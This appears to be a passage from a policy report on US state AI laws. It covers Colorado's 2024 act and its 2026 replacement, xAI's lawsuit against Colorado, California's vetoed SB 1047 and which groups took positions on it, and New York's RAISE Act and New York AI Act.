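The act also relied on disparate impact, which federal agencies were abandoning. In Executive Order 14281 of April 2025, President Trump argued that liability for unequal effects pushes employers toward racial balancing to avoid lawsuits. The order told federal agencies to give such cases low priority.

In a December 2025 executive order against state AI laws, President Trump used Colorado's act as an example, warning that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. The order also established an AI Litigation Task Force at the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

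The warning has some basis. If two groups differ in what a model predicts, an accurate model will give them different average scores, and a company worried about liability might make the model less accurate to close the gap. But the act prohibited only unlawful effects, so an employer could generally have kept an accurate test of something the job required. Reducing bias can also make a model more accurate. Amazon's résumé tool, for example, marked down résumés containing the word "women's", which is not a measure of engineering ability.

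### xAI's lawsuit and the Justice Department

Elon Musk's company xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, sued Weiser in federal court on April 9, 2026, less than three months before the act was due to take effect. The company brought six constitutional claims, mainly under the First Amendment and the Equal Protection Clause, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*.

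xAI's First Amendment claim rests on the idea that developing a model is a form of expression. On this theory, a state that requires a developer to make a model's outputs less discriminatory is dictating the developer's speech. Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the act requires developers to "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems".

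The company also argues that the act is too vague. *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act*, from Mealey's, reports the company's claim that the attorney general could enforce the act arbitrarily because it does not adequately define "high-risk artificial intelligence system", "algorithmic discrimination" or "historical discrimination". Another claim is that Colorado was regulating business outside its borders.

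The equal protection claim focuses on the act's exemption of certain uses of AI to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination" from its definition of algorithmic discrimination. xAI argues that Colorado was therefore banning discrimination against some groups while permitting it against others.

The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on April 24. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* shows that the department relied on the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which lets the federal government intervene in equal protection cases that the US attorney general certifies as important. Weiser did not oppose the department's request to intervene. The intervention appears to have been the first federal attempt of its kind against a state AI law, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*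 (2026).

The department's argument is broader than xAI's objection to the exemption. The department argues that a deployer that has to monitor its results and correct risks will feel pressure to adjust its system until disparities disappear, even if no court has found them unlawful. If "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance", as the department claims in its complaint, the law would cause companies to discriminate.

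Weiser has not yet had to answer these arguments in court, because a judge suspended the deadlines. But the act's text supports several replies. The act regulated high-risk systems because of their role in consequential decisions, and rejecting a loan application is an action even when software does it. It also disclaimed any obligation that would infringe on freedom of speech. This reply is weaker for the statements developers had to publish, which did compel speech. The act defined two of the three terms challenged as vague, but not "historical discrimination". As for its reach, the act protected only Colorado residents.

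The calibration argument depends on how companies respond to a disparity. An employer might stop its software from penalizing career breaks, which removes an irrelevant criterion for everyone, or it might raise women's scores because they are women. The Justice Department's argument is strongest if companies would adjust scores by sex. But in 1991 Congress banned employers from adjusting test scores by race or sex, and the act's definition of algorithmic discrimination included differential treatment.

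Supreme Court precedent partly supports each side. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Court ruled that New Haven could not discard the results of a firefighters' promotion exam merely because white candidates had done better and the city feared a disparate-impact suit. But the Court left disparate-impact liability in place, and in 2015 it accepted such claims in housing. It has not decided whether that liability can conflict with equal protection.

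The diversity exemption was harder for Colorado to defend. It was narrower than xAI's description suggests, since it applied only when a company's sole purpose was to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants, and it did not mention choosing among the people in that pool. But it could have allowed a company to favor some racial groups in recruitment, and a court might have struck it down. That would not necessarily have invalidated the duty of care.

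### What SB 26-189 removed and kept

Polis had already released draft language for a replacement in March, and the legislature passed SB 26-189 on May 12, 2026. The governor signed it two days later. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) differs from the 2024 act on almost every duty:

| Duty | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Developers and deployers | None |
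| Risk-management program | Deployers | None |
| Impact assessment | Deployers, every year and after major changes | None |
| Report of discrimination to the attorney general | Developers and deployers, within 90 days | None |
| Developer's information for deployers | Included tests for bias and steps to reduce it | Intended uses, training-data categories, known limits and risks, instructions |
| Notice before a decision | Directly to the person where possible | A prominent public notice or link is enough |
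| Explanation after an adverse decision | Main reasons, the system's role, types and sources of data | The decision and the system's role, within 30 days; details of the data on request |
| Correction of personal data | Yes | Yes, but not of opinions, predictions or scores |
| Human review | If technically feasible | To the extent commercially reasonable |

Like the last version of California's AB 1018, the new law does not require anyone to look for discrimination. In the hiring example, a rejected woman can ask for a human review, but even a careful review of her application might not reveal a pattern across 400 applicants.

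SB 26-189 also requires a less detailed explanation than the 2024 act did. The 2024 act required the "principal reason or reasons" for an adverse decision. The new law requires a plain-language description of the decision and of the system's part in it, so an applicant could learn that software ranked her low without learning why. The attorney general can require more detail through rules.

The new law weakened the right to human review by letting a company refuse a review that is technically possible but commercially unreasonable, which may include one that costs too much. It also strengthened the right by setting standards for human review, which the 2024 act did not define. The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, and must not simply default to the system's output.

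SB 26-189 broadens coverage in some ways and narrows it in others. It applies to companies of any size and to nonprofits, as Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains in *A view from DC* (2026). But it covers a system only if the output affects the outcome of a decision. Under the 2024 act, it was enough that the output assisted in the decision and could have changed the outcome. The new law also drops legal services and exempts most health-care organizations, except when they act as employers. Insurers that follow Colorado's separate insurance rules on algorithms still count as complying, as they did under the old act. Creditors can use their existing federal notices if these contain the required information.

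The liability provision may be the most useful new one for people who suffer discrimination. Developers and deployers can both be liable under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws for a decision that an automated system materially influenced, and a court divides the fault between them. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as the developer intended or marketed it. Polis's March draft would have made the developer liable in that situation and the deployer liable if it changed or misused the tool, according to Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). The final law also cancels contract terms that would make one company pay for the other's discrimination. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) advised companies to review their AI vendor contracts immediately.

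These provisions do not create a new right to sue. A plaintiff still has to prove discrimination under the older laws, which may be harder without impact assessments. Only the attorney general can enforce SB 26-189. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation if it can be fixed, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first fiscal year, assuming the new law would take less than half of one full-time employee's time.

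### How supporters of regulation judged the trade

Senator Robert Rodriguez was a lead sponsor of both the 2024 act and its replacement, SB 26-189. The original act's lead House sponsors, Brianna Titone and Manny Rutinel, also sponsored the replacement, which passed with support from both parties.

The privacy group EPIC criticized the bill on the day Polis signed it, writing that it removed many important safety and testing requirements, including the duty of care, risk programs and impact assessments. EPIC called the remaining rights limited, objected that many of the industries most likely to use automated decisions were exempt, and noted that individuals could not sue companies for violating their rights under the law.

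EPIC describes the losses accurately, but by May 2026 the 2024 act was unlikely to take effect as written. Its enforcement was on hold, the governor wanted to change it, and the Justice Department was trying to have it struck down, so Colorado might never have enforced it. SB 26-189 gives people modest rights that are more likely to survive in court, but it lacks the 2024 act's means of preventing discrimination before it happens.

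California's privacy agency has finished its own rules on automated decisions, which take effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as SB 26-189. They apply only to larger businesses and those that handle or sell a lot of personal data, and only when software substantially replaces human judgment. Colorado's law also covers tools that assist a human decision-maker. But California generally requires businesses to let people opt out of an automated decision or appeal it to a person who can overturn it, a choice Colorado does not give them. There are some exceptions, including for certain hiring tools.

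### The draft rules and the paused lawsuit

Weiser has until January 1, 2027, to adopt rules on explanations, data correction and human review. The Department of Law published a revised draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. The department told businesses it would focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while they adjusted to the law.

The US Chamber of Commerce wanted a firmer guarantee. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the hearing, it argued that such a statement does not bind the attorney general and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. It also asked the department to publish an estimate of compliance costs and to narrow a presumption about when a tool materially influences a decision.

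Consumer and privacy groups, by contrast, wanted the draft strengthened. EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay called it a positive step but argued that it left deployers ways to evade responsibility. EPIC's Kara Williams made the same case at the hearing.

The court case could delay enforcement more than either side's comments could. On April 27, 2026, a magistrate judge approved a joint request for a pause. The order bars Weiser from starting investigations or enforcement actions over violations of SB 24-205 or of any replacement passed in the same session. It covers violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned request for a preliminary injunction. Jenner & Block described this as an agreement not to enforce the act against xAI, but the order's wording is not limited to that company.

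The pause also covered the six months between the old duties' planned start date and January 1, 2027, when SB 26-189 repeals the old text. Weiser confirmed that his office would not enforce those duties during the summer, according to *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026) by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

Lawyers have read xAI's filing deadline in different ways. Davis Wright Tremaine counted 28 days from the signing of SB 26-189, which would have made the deadline June 11. The order can also be read as starting the clock when the attorney general adopts final rules. The docket showed no injunction request by mid-November, which fits that reading. On that reading, if Weiser adopts the rules on January 1, xAI will have until January 29 to file. The court will then need time to rule, so unless it changes the order, SB 26-189 will be in force for weeks or months while the attorney general cannot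 act on violations.

The case may also end without a ruling on the constitutional questions. SB 26-189 omits the duty of care and the diversity exemption, which EPIC noted could make some or all of xAI's claims moot. The new law would not cover a general-purpose chatbot like Grok if nobody marketed or intended it for consequential decisions and its usage policy prohibited that use. However, Davis Wright Tremaine reported that xAI intended to continue the lawsuit. The 2024 act remained a federal target after Polis signed its replacement. Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (July 2026) reported that a new federal proposal still named Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination.

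## SB 1047: which groups took a position and which did not

SB 1047, a frontier AI bill, went through the California legislature alongside AB 2930. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it on February 7, 2024, eight days before Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 2930. Some of the same committees heard both bills, so groups bargaining over AB 2930 could easily have written to the same staff about SB 1047. Judging by the lists of registered positions from April and June, most did not, but no civil-rights group registered opposition.

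### Which models the bill covered

SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, if the computing power cost more than $100 million. The most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth as much computing, according to *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a June 18 hearing. So the bill would not have covered any model that existed at the time of the hearing.

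A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations counted as the developer of a new one. Below that line, the original developer stayed responsible. The committee doubted that this was workable, because a little extra training can change how a model behaves. Leaked figures, which the committee considered roughly right, suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. OpenAI told customers that fine-tuning begins to change its models after 50 to 100 examples, which the committee converted to about 200,000 tokens. As a share of the original training text, that is

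200,000 / 13,000,000,000,000 ≈ 0.000000015,

or one part in 65 million. The bill's line, by contrast, was at 30 percent of the computing that made a model a covered one in the first place. A customer could therefore alter a model while its original developer remained responsible for it.

The bill worried companies that let anyone download their models. Meta argued that developers would release fewer models openly if they feared being held responsible for every later use, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). The committee's amendments let a new state body adjust the computing thresholds from 2027 and limited the shutdown duty to copies of a model that the developer controlled.

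### What counted as a critical harm

The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms". In the June version, these were:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model acting on its own in a way that would be a serious or violent felony for a person;
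- other harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

Harm from information that was already publicly accessible did not count.

The $500 million threshold applied only to certain kinds of damage. Suppose a hiring tool built on a covered model wrongly rejected 100,000 women, and each lost $10,000 in pay. The total would be $1 billion, twice the threshold, but rejecting a job applicant is neither a cyberattack nor a violent felony. A court would also have had trouble treating lost wages as a harm to public safety and security. SB 1047 would not have directly addressed algorithmic discrimination, however many people were affected.

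### What developers would have had to do

Under the final version of the bill, as summarized on CalMatters' tracking page *SB 1047* (2024), a developer needed its safety protocol and shutdown capability in place before training a covered model. The June version required the protocol to name specific tests and describe shutdown conditions. A developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. It also had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General. Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to check whether a customer intended to train a covered model.

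SB 1047 would have required developers to hire a third-party auditor every year from January 1, 2026. The coalition behind AB 2930 had asked for independent audits in April but did not get them. Yet Bauer-Kahan's own privacy committee was the first to make audits mandatory in SB 1047. One likely reason for the difference is that AB 2930 covered far more organizations, many of them much smaller.

SB 1047's potential penalties were also larger than those in AB 2930, which set a penalty of $25,000 for a violation involving discrimination. Under the June version of SB 1047, the Attorney General could recover up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. For a model that cost $200 million to develop, excluding labor, those limits were $20 million and $60 million.

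SB 1047 would also have extended whistleblower protections to employees who told the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their employer had broken no law. Existing California law mainly protected employees who reported violations of state law. Bauer-Kahan told The Markup that she helped add the new protections because people in the industry felt muzzled by nondisclosure agreements.

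Some earlier calls for whistleblower protection came from disputes over discrimination and AI ethics. Google employees called for it in 2021 after the co-leads of the company's Ethical AI team, one of them DAIR's founder Timnit Gebru, lost their jobs. That year, Ifeoma Ozoma, a former Instagram employee, co-sponsored a California bill that let workers talk about discrimination and harassment despite nondisclosure agreements. But SB 1047 would have given little new protection to an engineer who discovered that a model was biased, unless the same facts pointed to a critical harm or a violation of the bill.

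The part of SB 1047 closest to the concerns of equity groups was CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster. *SB 1047* (2024), an April analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, quotes Washington Post figures on the gap in computing power that CalCompute was meant to narrow. Stanford's Natural Language Processing Group had 68 of the specialized chips that AI research needs, while Meta wanted 350,000. Wiener said that CalCompute would let startups, researchers and community groups take part in developing large AI systems. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, praised CalCompute although it opposed the bill. The final version scaled the plan back, calling for a consortium to design the cluster by January 2026, and only if lawmakers funded the work.

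### The registered positions compared

The table below compares organizations' positions on AB 2930 and SB 1047 in 2024. The AB 2930 positions come from the California Senate Judiciary Committee's July 2 analysis and the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Senate Third Reading Packet* (2024), which gives positions as of August 28. The two sources agree for every organization in the table. The SB 1047 positions come from the Assembly privacy committee's June 18 analysis.

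| Organization | AB 2930 (July 2 and August 28) | SB 1047 (June 18) |
|---|---|---|
| TechEquity | Support | Not listed |
| Greenlining Institute | Support | Not listed |
| Equal Rights Advocates | Support | Not listed |
| Legal Aid at Work | Support | Not listed |
| Center on Race and Digital Justice | Support | Not listed |
| Center for Democracy and Technology | Support | Not listed |
| Consumer Reports | Support | Not listed |
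| Economic Security California Action | Support | Support (co-sponsor) |
| SEIU California | Not listed; support if amended on April 3 | Support |
| Oakland Privacy | Not listed; support if amended on April 3 | Support if amended |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation | Oppose | Support if amended |
| ACLU California Action | Oppose | Not listed |
| Latino Community Foundation | Not listed | Support |
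| Encode Justice | Not listed | Support (co-sponsor) |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Not listed | Support (co-sponsor) |
| Consumer Technology Association | Oppose | Oppose |

AB 2930's remaining supporters, including the East Bay Community Law Center, Rise Economy and the California Employment Lawyers Association, are also missing from the SB 1047 list. Only Economic Security California Action, which works on economic inequality and corporate power, formally supported both bills. It appears on the SB 1047 list as Economic Security Project Action.

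Economic Security supported SB 1047 partly on competition grounds. It told the Senate committee that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to cloud computing and large models, which put smaller companies at a disadvantage. The April and June versions of the bill required developers and cloud companies to publish their prices and banned "unlawful discrimination" in pricing and access. This clause protected companies that wanted to buy computing power or use a model, but not people affected by decisions that the model influenced.

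SEIU California and Oakland Privacy, a local privacy group, had signed the April letter on AB 2930. By June, SEIU California supported SB 1047, and Oakland Privacy offered to support it if Wiener amended it. EFF, which opposed AB 2930, made the same offer. The committee's summary of arguments does not list the changes either group wanted. EFF had objected to AB 2930's breadth. That objection would have had less force against SB 1047, which covered one narrow class of models, but this is only a guess at EFF's reasoning.

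The Latino Community Foundation is the clearest example of a racial-equity organization among the listed supporters of SB 1047. It was on the list in June but not in April. Most of the other 38 supporters in June were AI safety organizations, startups and investors. All the opponents were companies or business groups.

These lists have gaps. A regional council of the Iron Workers union appears as a supporter of SB 1047 in April, is missing in June, and appears again among the supporters that the sponsors named in September. The AB 2930 lists may also be out of date in places. Insurers and banks still appear as opponents on August 28, after the Senate Appropriations Committee limited the bill to employment. They may have objected as employers, or staff may have carried old positions forward. The second possibility also makes the unchanged list of supporters weak evidence that every group still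 wanted the narrowed bill.

### Who joined later

The June list came more than two months before the legislature's final votes. The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 on August 28, and the Senate approved the final version by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Between the June list and those votes, the campaign gained support well beyond the AI safety field.

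After the veto, the bill's three sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, listed their allies in a press release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). They named the women's rights group National Organization for Women, the family advocacy group Parents Together, and several unions, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the California Federation of Labor Unions. Accountable Tech, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, sponsored a petition with more than 7,000 signatures in support of the bill.

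The National Organization for Women and the Latino Community Foundation, which work for groups that civil-rights law protects, were among SB 1047's supporters. However, the press release is a campaign document. It does not show when each ally joined or how much work it did, and its list ends with "and more". Of the organizations that had negotiated over AB 2930, only Economic Security and SEIU are on the list.

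### Explanations for the silence

Explanations for the missing names are mostly inference. Some groups may have disagreed with the bill. After it passed, Alex Hanna, head of research at DAIR, told the public broadcaster KQED that lawmakers were paying too much attention to existential risk and too little to preventing specific forms of discrimination, as SB 1047 showed. The bill, she said, "got the most noise for God knows what reason". She wanted lawmakers to consider banning facial recognition in criminal investigations, where it had already led to racial discrimination, and to have contractors adopt government standards for potentially discriminatory technology.

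Hanna was criticizing lawmakers' priorities, which is different from asking them to reject the duties in SB 1047. DAIR is not on the June list as an opponent. It is also missing from the July and August lists for AB 2930, a bill much closer to its concerns, so its absence from a list is weak evidence of its views.

Samantha Gordon, TechEquity's chief program officer, was more positive. She told KQED that California still had "gaping holes" in its AI rules after AB 2930 failed, and that the state needed laws on discrimination, disclosure, transparency and uses of AI harmful enough to ban. But she also saw important progress in the passage of SB 1047 and of SB 892, a bill on standards for the AI services that state agencies buy. TechEquity had lobbied for AB 2930 and had not registered a position on SB 1047 by June, though not out of hostility to the bill.

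The groups' behavior on other bills is also evidence that disagreement was not the main reason for their silence on SB 1047. When they disliked a bill, as with the first version of AB 2930 and later SB 420, they said so in writing. If many had thought SB 1047 harmful, at least a few would probably have filed a similar letter.

For some groups, the better explanation for not taking a position is that the bill was outside their field. Legal Aid at Work, which represents workers, has no special knowledge of biological weapons or attacks on power grids, and neither do Equal Rights Advocates or the Greenlining Institute. The bill excluded job, loan and housing decisions from its definition of harm, so it would not have helped most of the people they serve.

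This explanation is less convincing for TechEquity, CDT and Consumer Reports, which all work on broad technology policy. The Assembly committee quoted TechEquity's AI principles in its analysis of SB 1047. One of those principles puts the burden on developers, vendors and deployers to show that their tools do no harm, which is close to what SB 1047 would have required of frontier developers.

Encode Justice, a youth organization that campaigns against harms from AI, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund sponsored SB 1047 but are not on the July and August lists of AB 2930's supporters. Few people would conclude from this that the two groups opposed civil-rights protections, since they had their own bill to pass, as did AB 2930's supporters.

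Time and staff were limited too. The committee heard SB 1047 on June 18, Bauer-Kahan published her main amendments to AB 2930 on June 24, and the Senate hearing on AB 2930 was on July 2. A small organization negotiating definitions and notice requirements in those weeks had little time to study computing thresholds. Still, a short letter of support takes far less work than a negotiation, and Oakland Privacy took a position on both bills. A staff shortage is less convincing as an explanation for a large organization like Consumer Reports.

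Finally, some groups may have stayed quiet for tactical reasons, though there is no direct evidence of this. Bauer-Kahan was their main ally on AB 2930, and her committee defended SB 1047, calling its assessments and restrictions the "bare minimum" that Californians should expect. Attacking SB 1047 would have meant quarreling with her in the middle of a negotiation. This would explain the lack of opponents better than the lack of supporters, because endorsing a bill she favored was unlikely to offend her. Groups might also have worried that endorsing SB 1047 would lose them the support of Microsoft, which had backed AB 2930 early in the year and opposed SB 1047.

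A difference in priorities fits the record best, since it accounts for the missing letters on both sides and is consistent with both Gordon's praise for the bill and Hanna's complaint about it. The sponsors tried to win over people who doubted the most extreme scenarios. In another KQED report, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund argued that people didn't have to believe in an "AI-terminator" to support SB 1047, since hackers and foreign states could use generative AI to attack infrastructure or design bioweapons.

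### The veto and where a model is used

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill did not consider whether an AI system operates in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. A large model would have faced strict rules even for basic tasks. Newsom also warned that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so a law aimed only at the largest ones could give the public a false sense of security.

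Wiener replied that the message criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He added that he would have welcomed these comments while lawmakers could still amend the text. Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, blamed the influence of the technology industry.

Newsom's point about small models has some merit. The June version let regulators change the computing threshold but not the $100 million cost threshold. The Assembly committee noted that if training became much cheaper, dangerous models could fall below the cost threshold, and the legislature would have to act again.

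Newsom's point about use sounds much like the civil-rights critique. AB 2930 focused on critical decisions, and Hanna wanted lawmakers to start from particular uses, such as facial recognition in policing. Both she and Newsom thought a law should consider where people encounter AI.

Business groups had made the same point months earlier, but for a different purpose. The California Chamber of Commerce told the Assembly committee that SB 1047 regulated "AI technology as opposed to its high-risk applications". Fortune (2024) reported that opponents also complained that developers would fear liability for what their customers did with a model. The Chamber wanted liability to rest with the person who intended to do harm, whereas Hanna wanted more regulation of harmful uses, including bans. The Chamber had also opposed AB 2930 in April, although that bill regulated the kind of high-risk applications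 the Chamber said lawmakers should focus on.

A law based on use would also have missed much of what SB 1047 was for, because someone planning an attack with a stolen model would not complete an impact assessment or send a notice. Only the developer can test and secure the model before that happens. But testing whether a model can help build weapons does not show whether a landlord's screening software rejects Black applicants more often. Gerard de Graaf, the European Union's representative in San Francisco, treated the bills as complements, telling CalMatters that AB 2930, SB 1047 and a bill on labeling AI-generated content would together achieve most of what the EU's AI Act sets out to do.

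In his veto message, Newsom shared the civil-rights groups' interest in how people use AI. But AB 2930, the broad bill they wanted on the uses he described, had died in the Senate four weeks before the veto, so he never had to decide whether to sign it.

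## New York's two bills: the RAISE Act and the New York AI Act

On June 12, 2025, the New York State Senate passed the RAISE Act, a frontier bill, and the New York AI Act, a discrimination bill. The Assembly passed the RAISE Act the same day, and it has since become law. The New York AI Act went to the Assembly but did not get a vote there. As in California, different groups campaigned for the two bills, and no civil-rights group is known to have opposed the frontier bill.

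### The RAISE Act before and after the governor's changes

Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which resembled California's vetoed SB 1047. The version the legislature passed covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing, according to National Law Review's *Recent Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Privacy Legislation in New York State* (2026). It required large developers to publish a safety protocol, assess whether releasing a model would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", and report safety incidents to the attorney general.

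Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it. In her signing memo, she objected that the bill as passed would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026, repealed the earlier text and copied much of the replacement from SB 53, California's 2025 frontier law. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, suggest that the SB 53 approach also seemed less likely to provoke the industry. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

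The table compares the two versions. It draws on Phillips-Robins and Singer, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, and the final text from the New York State Senate.

| | Passed in June 2025 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the fullest duties | Defined by computing | Those with a frontier model and more than $500 million in annual revenue |
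| Scale of harm | 100 casualties or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | Not banned |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To a new state office within 72 hours; to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
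| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

The biggest change was that the final text dropped the ban on risky releases. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, but it chooses its own tests and risk thresholds. The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own framework, misleads the public or fails to report an incident, but releasing a dangerous model is not in itself a violation. The penalties are also small for companies of this size. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for a first violation is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, compared with 2 percent under the June text.

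The final law is stricter than California's SB 53 in some ways. Developers have three days to report an incident, compared with 15 in California. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, and the large developers pay its costs. Every two years, they must also file a disclosure statement with the office that names their major owners. But individuals cannot sue under the law, and it does not include SB 53's whistleblower protections.

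The RAISE Act's definition of catastrophic risk, like SB 1047's definition of critical harm, covers only dangers such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. A biased hiring or lending tool would not normally qualify.

### What the New York AI Act would require

Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Assemblywoman Michaelle Solages sponsored the New York AI Act (S1169). The version that the State Senate passed in June 2026 covers systems that are a substantial factor in decisions about jobs, education, housing, health care, finance, legal services or family matters such as adoption. It also covers systems that materially affect a person's rights, safety or welfare.

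Like Colorado's 2024 act, the New York AI Act would require developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It defines discrimination as "unjustified" differential treatment or impacts, the wording Google had objected to in California. It also has an exemption for efforts to increase diversity, similar to the one xAI challenged in Colorado.

A deployer would have to tell people at the start that it was using AI to make or assist a decision, and tell them again within ten days of the decision. They could then appeal to a trained person with the authority to change the result. The deployer would have 45 days to answer, or 90 if it needed an extension. The bill would also require human review of every decision made with a high-risk system, even if nobody appealed. In the earlier hiring example, the employer would need someone to review the outcomes for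 all 400 applicants, which would take up much of the time the software saved.

An earlier version of the bill included a right to opt out of an AI decision and a private right of action (EPIC, 2026), but the May 2026 amendments left out both. A person might still be able to sue over a failure to take reasonable care, because the bill makes that failure an unlawful practice under the state's Human Rights Law, which individuals can enforce in court. The attorney general would enforce the duties on notice, appeals and audits, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation for developers and $10,000 for deployers.

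The New York AI Act would require the independent audits that the California coalition asked for in AB 2930. Developers would need one within six months of offering a system and every year afterwards. Deployers would need one within six months of starting to use it, another a year later, and then one every two years. A tool could therefore reject people for months before its first audit. An auditor could not have done other work for the company in the previous 12 months, and its fee could not depend on the result.

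The bill also shifts part of the burden of proof to companies. If a company asks a court to dismiss an enforcement case, the court must presume that the AI system broke the law and caused the alleged harm. The company can rebut this with "clear and convincing evidence", but an audit alone is not enough. The presumption applies only to requests for dismissal, so a company that failed to rebut it would have to keep defending the case but would not automatically lose. In *S.1169-A (Gonzalez) / A.8884 (Solages)*, the Business Council of New York State called the presumption in the earlier version "guilty until proven innocent", which would overstate the effect of the current wording.

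State and local governments are exempt. A 2024 law, the LOADinG Act, deals with state agencies' use of automated decisions.

### Two Senate votes and none in the Assembly

Gonzalez introduced the bill on January 8, 2025, and the Senate passed it by 51 votes to 8 on June 12, according to FastDemocracy's *Relates to the development and use of certain artificial intelligence systems*. EPIC (2025) urged Assembly members to act, noting that their session ran only until June 17. The bill went to the Assembly's Ways and Means Committee and stayed there until January 7, 2026, when it died in the Assembly and returned to the Senate.

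Gonzalez held a public hearing on January 15 and amended the bill on May 29. The Senate passed it again on June 3, by 48 to 13, and sent it to the Assembly the same day. FastDemocracy shows no further action, and the 2026 session closed soon afterwards. A new legislature takes office in January 2027, so supporters will have to introduce the bill again.

### The dispute over audits and existing law

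Business witnesses at the January hearing argued that existing law prohibits discrimination by AI and that the audits would be expensive and unreliable. Gonzalez's *Hearing Report* (2026) gives their arguments and the replies, but she sponsored the bill and was not neutral.

Rahnold Thomas of the NAACP New York State Conference described a program meant to help people in low-income communities find work. Because the data showed that some applicants had been late to work, the algorithm began selecting people who lived near the office. It screened out residents of outer boroughs such as Queens and the Bronx, whose communities made up 90 percent of the people the program was supposed to serve. Thomas argued that laws against intentional discrimination do not cover a case like this.

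Disparate-impact law can reach algorithmic discrimination, but only if somebody notices the pattern. This strengthens the argument EPIC's Kara Williams made at the hearing, that New Yorkers cannot know whether AI helped decide about their jobs or housing and so cannot use the rights they already have. Tech:NYC, which represents technology companies, proposed a different remedy, in which the attorney general would test hiring and lending systems the way nonprofits use secret shoppers. This could uncover discrimination without a company's cooperation, but the state would have to find and test the tools itself.

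Tech:NYC and the Business Software Alliance also argued that there were not yet enough qualified auditors or agreed standards. Danny Manimbo of Schellman, an auditing firm, replied that accredited firms already audit companies against ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. According to the Business Council, he estimated that a first audit would cost $20,000 to $50,000, which the council considers too much for small businesses. The bill lets a company have its own employee do the audit if an outside audit would cost more than 1 percent of the company's market value. If an outside audit cost $50,000, this exception would cover companies worth less than $5 million.

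Corinne Worthington of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (STOP), a New York privacy group, supported the bill but shared some of the industry's doubts. She said that no existing framework could reliably determine whether an algorithm passes or fails. STOP wanted New York to write its own auditing rules. The amended bill instead allows companies to meet the audit requirement with a satisfactory ISO 42001 audit. That audit examines how a company manages AI, so it might not involve comparing the selection rates of men and women in the hiring example.

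### Who backed which bill

EPIC was the most visible supporter of the New York AI Act. It published *New York Artificial Intelligence Act (S1169A) Memo of Support* (2025) the day before the first Senate vote, arguing that companies and agencies had for years used automated decision systems with well-documented bias and errors. The Center for Democracy and Technology and the Consumer Federation of America testified alongside EPIC in January. So did the NAACP state conference, STOP, the economic-justice group New Economy Project, and two unions, the Communications Workers of America and DC 37.

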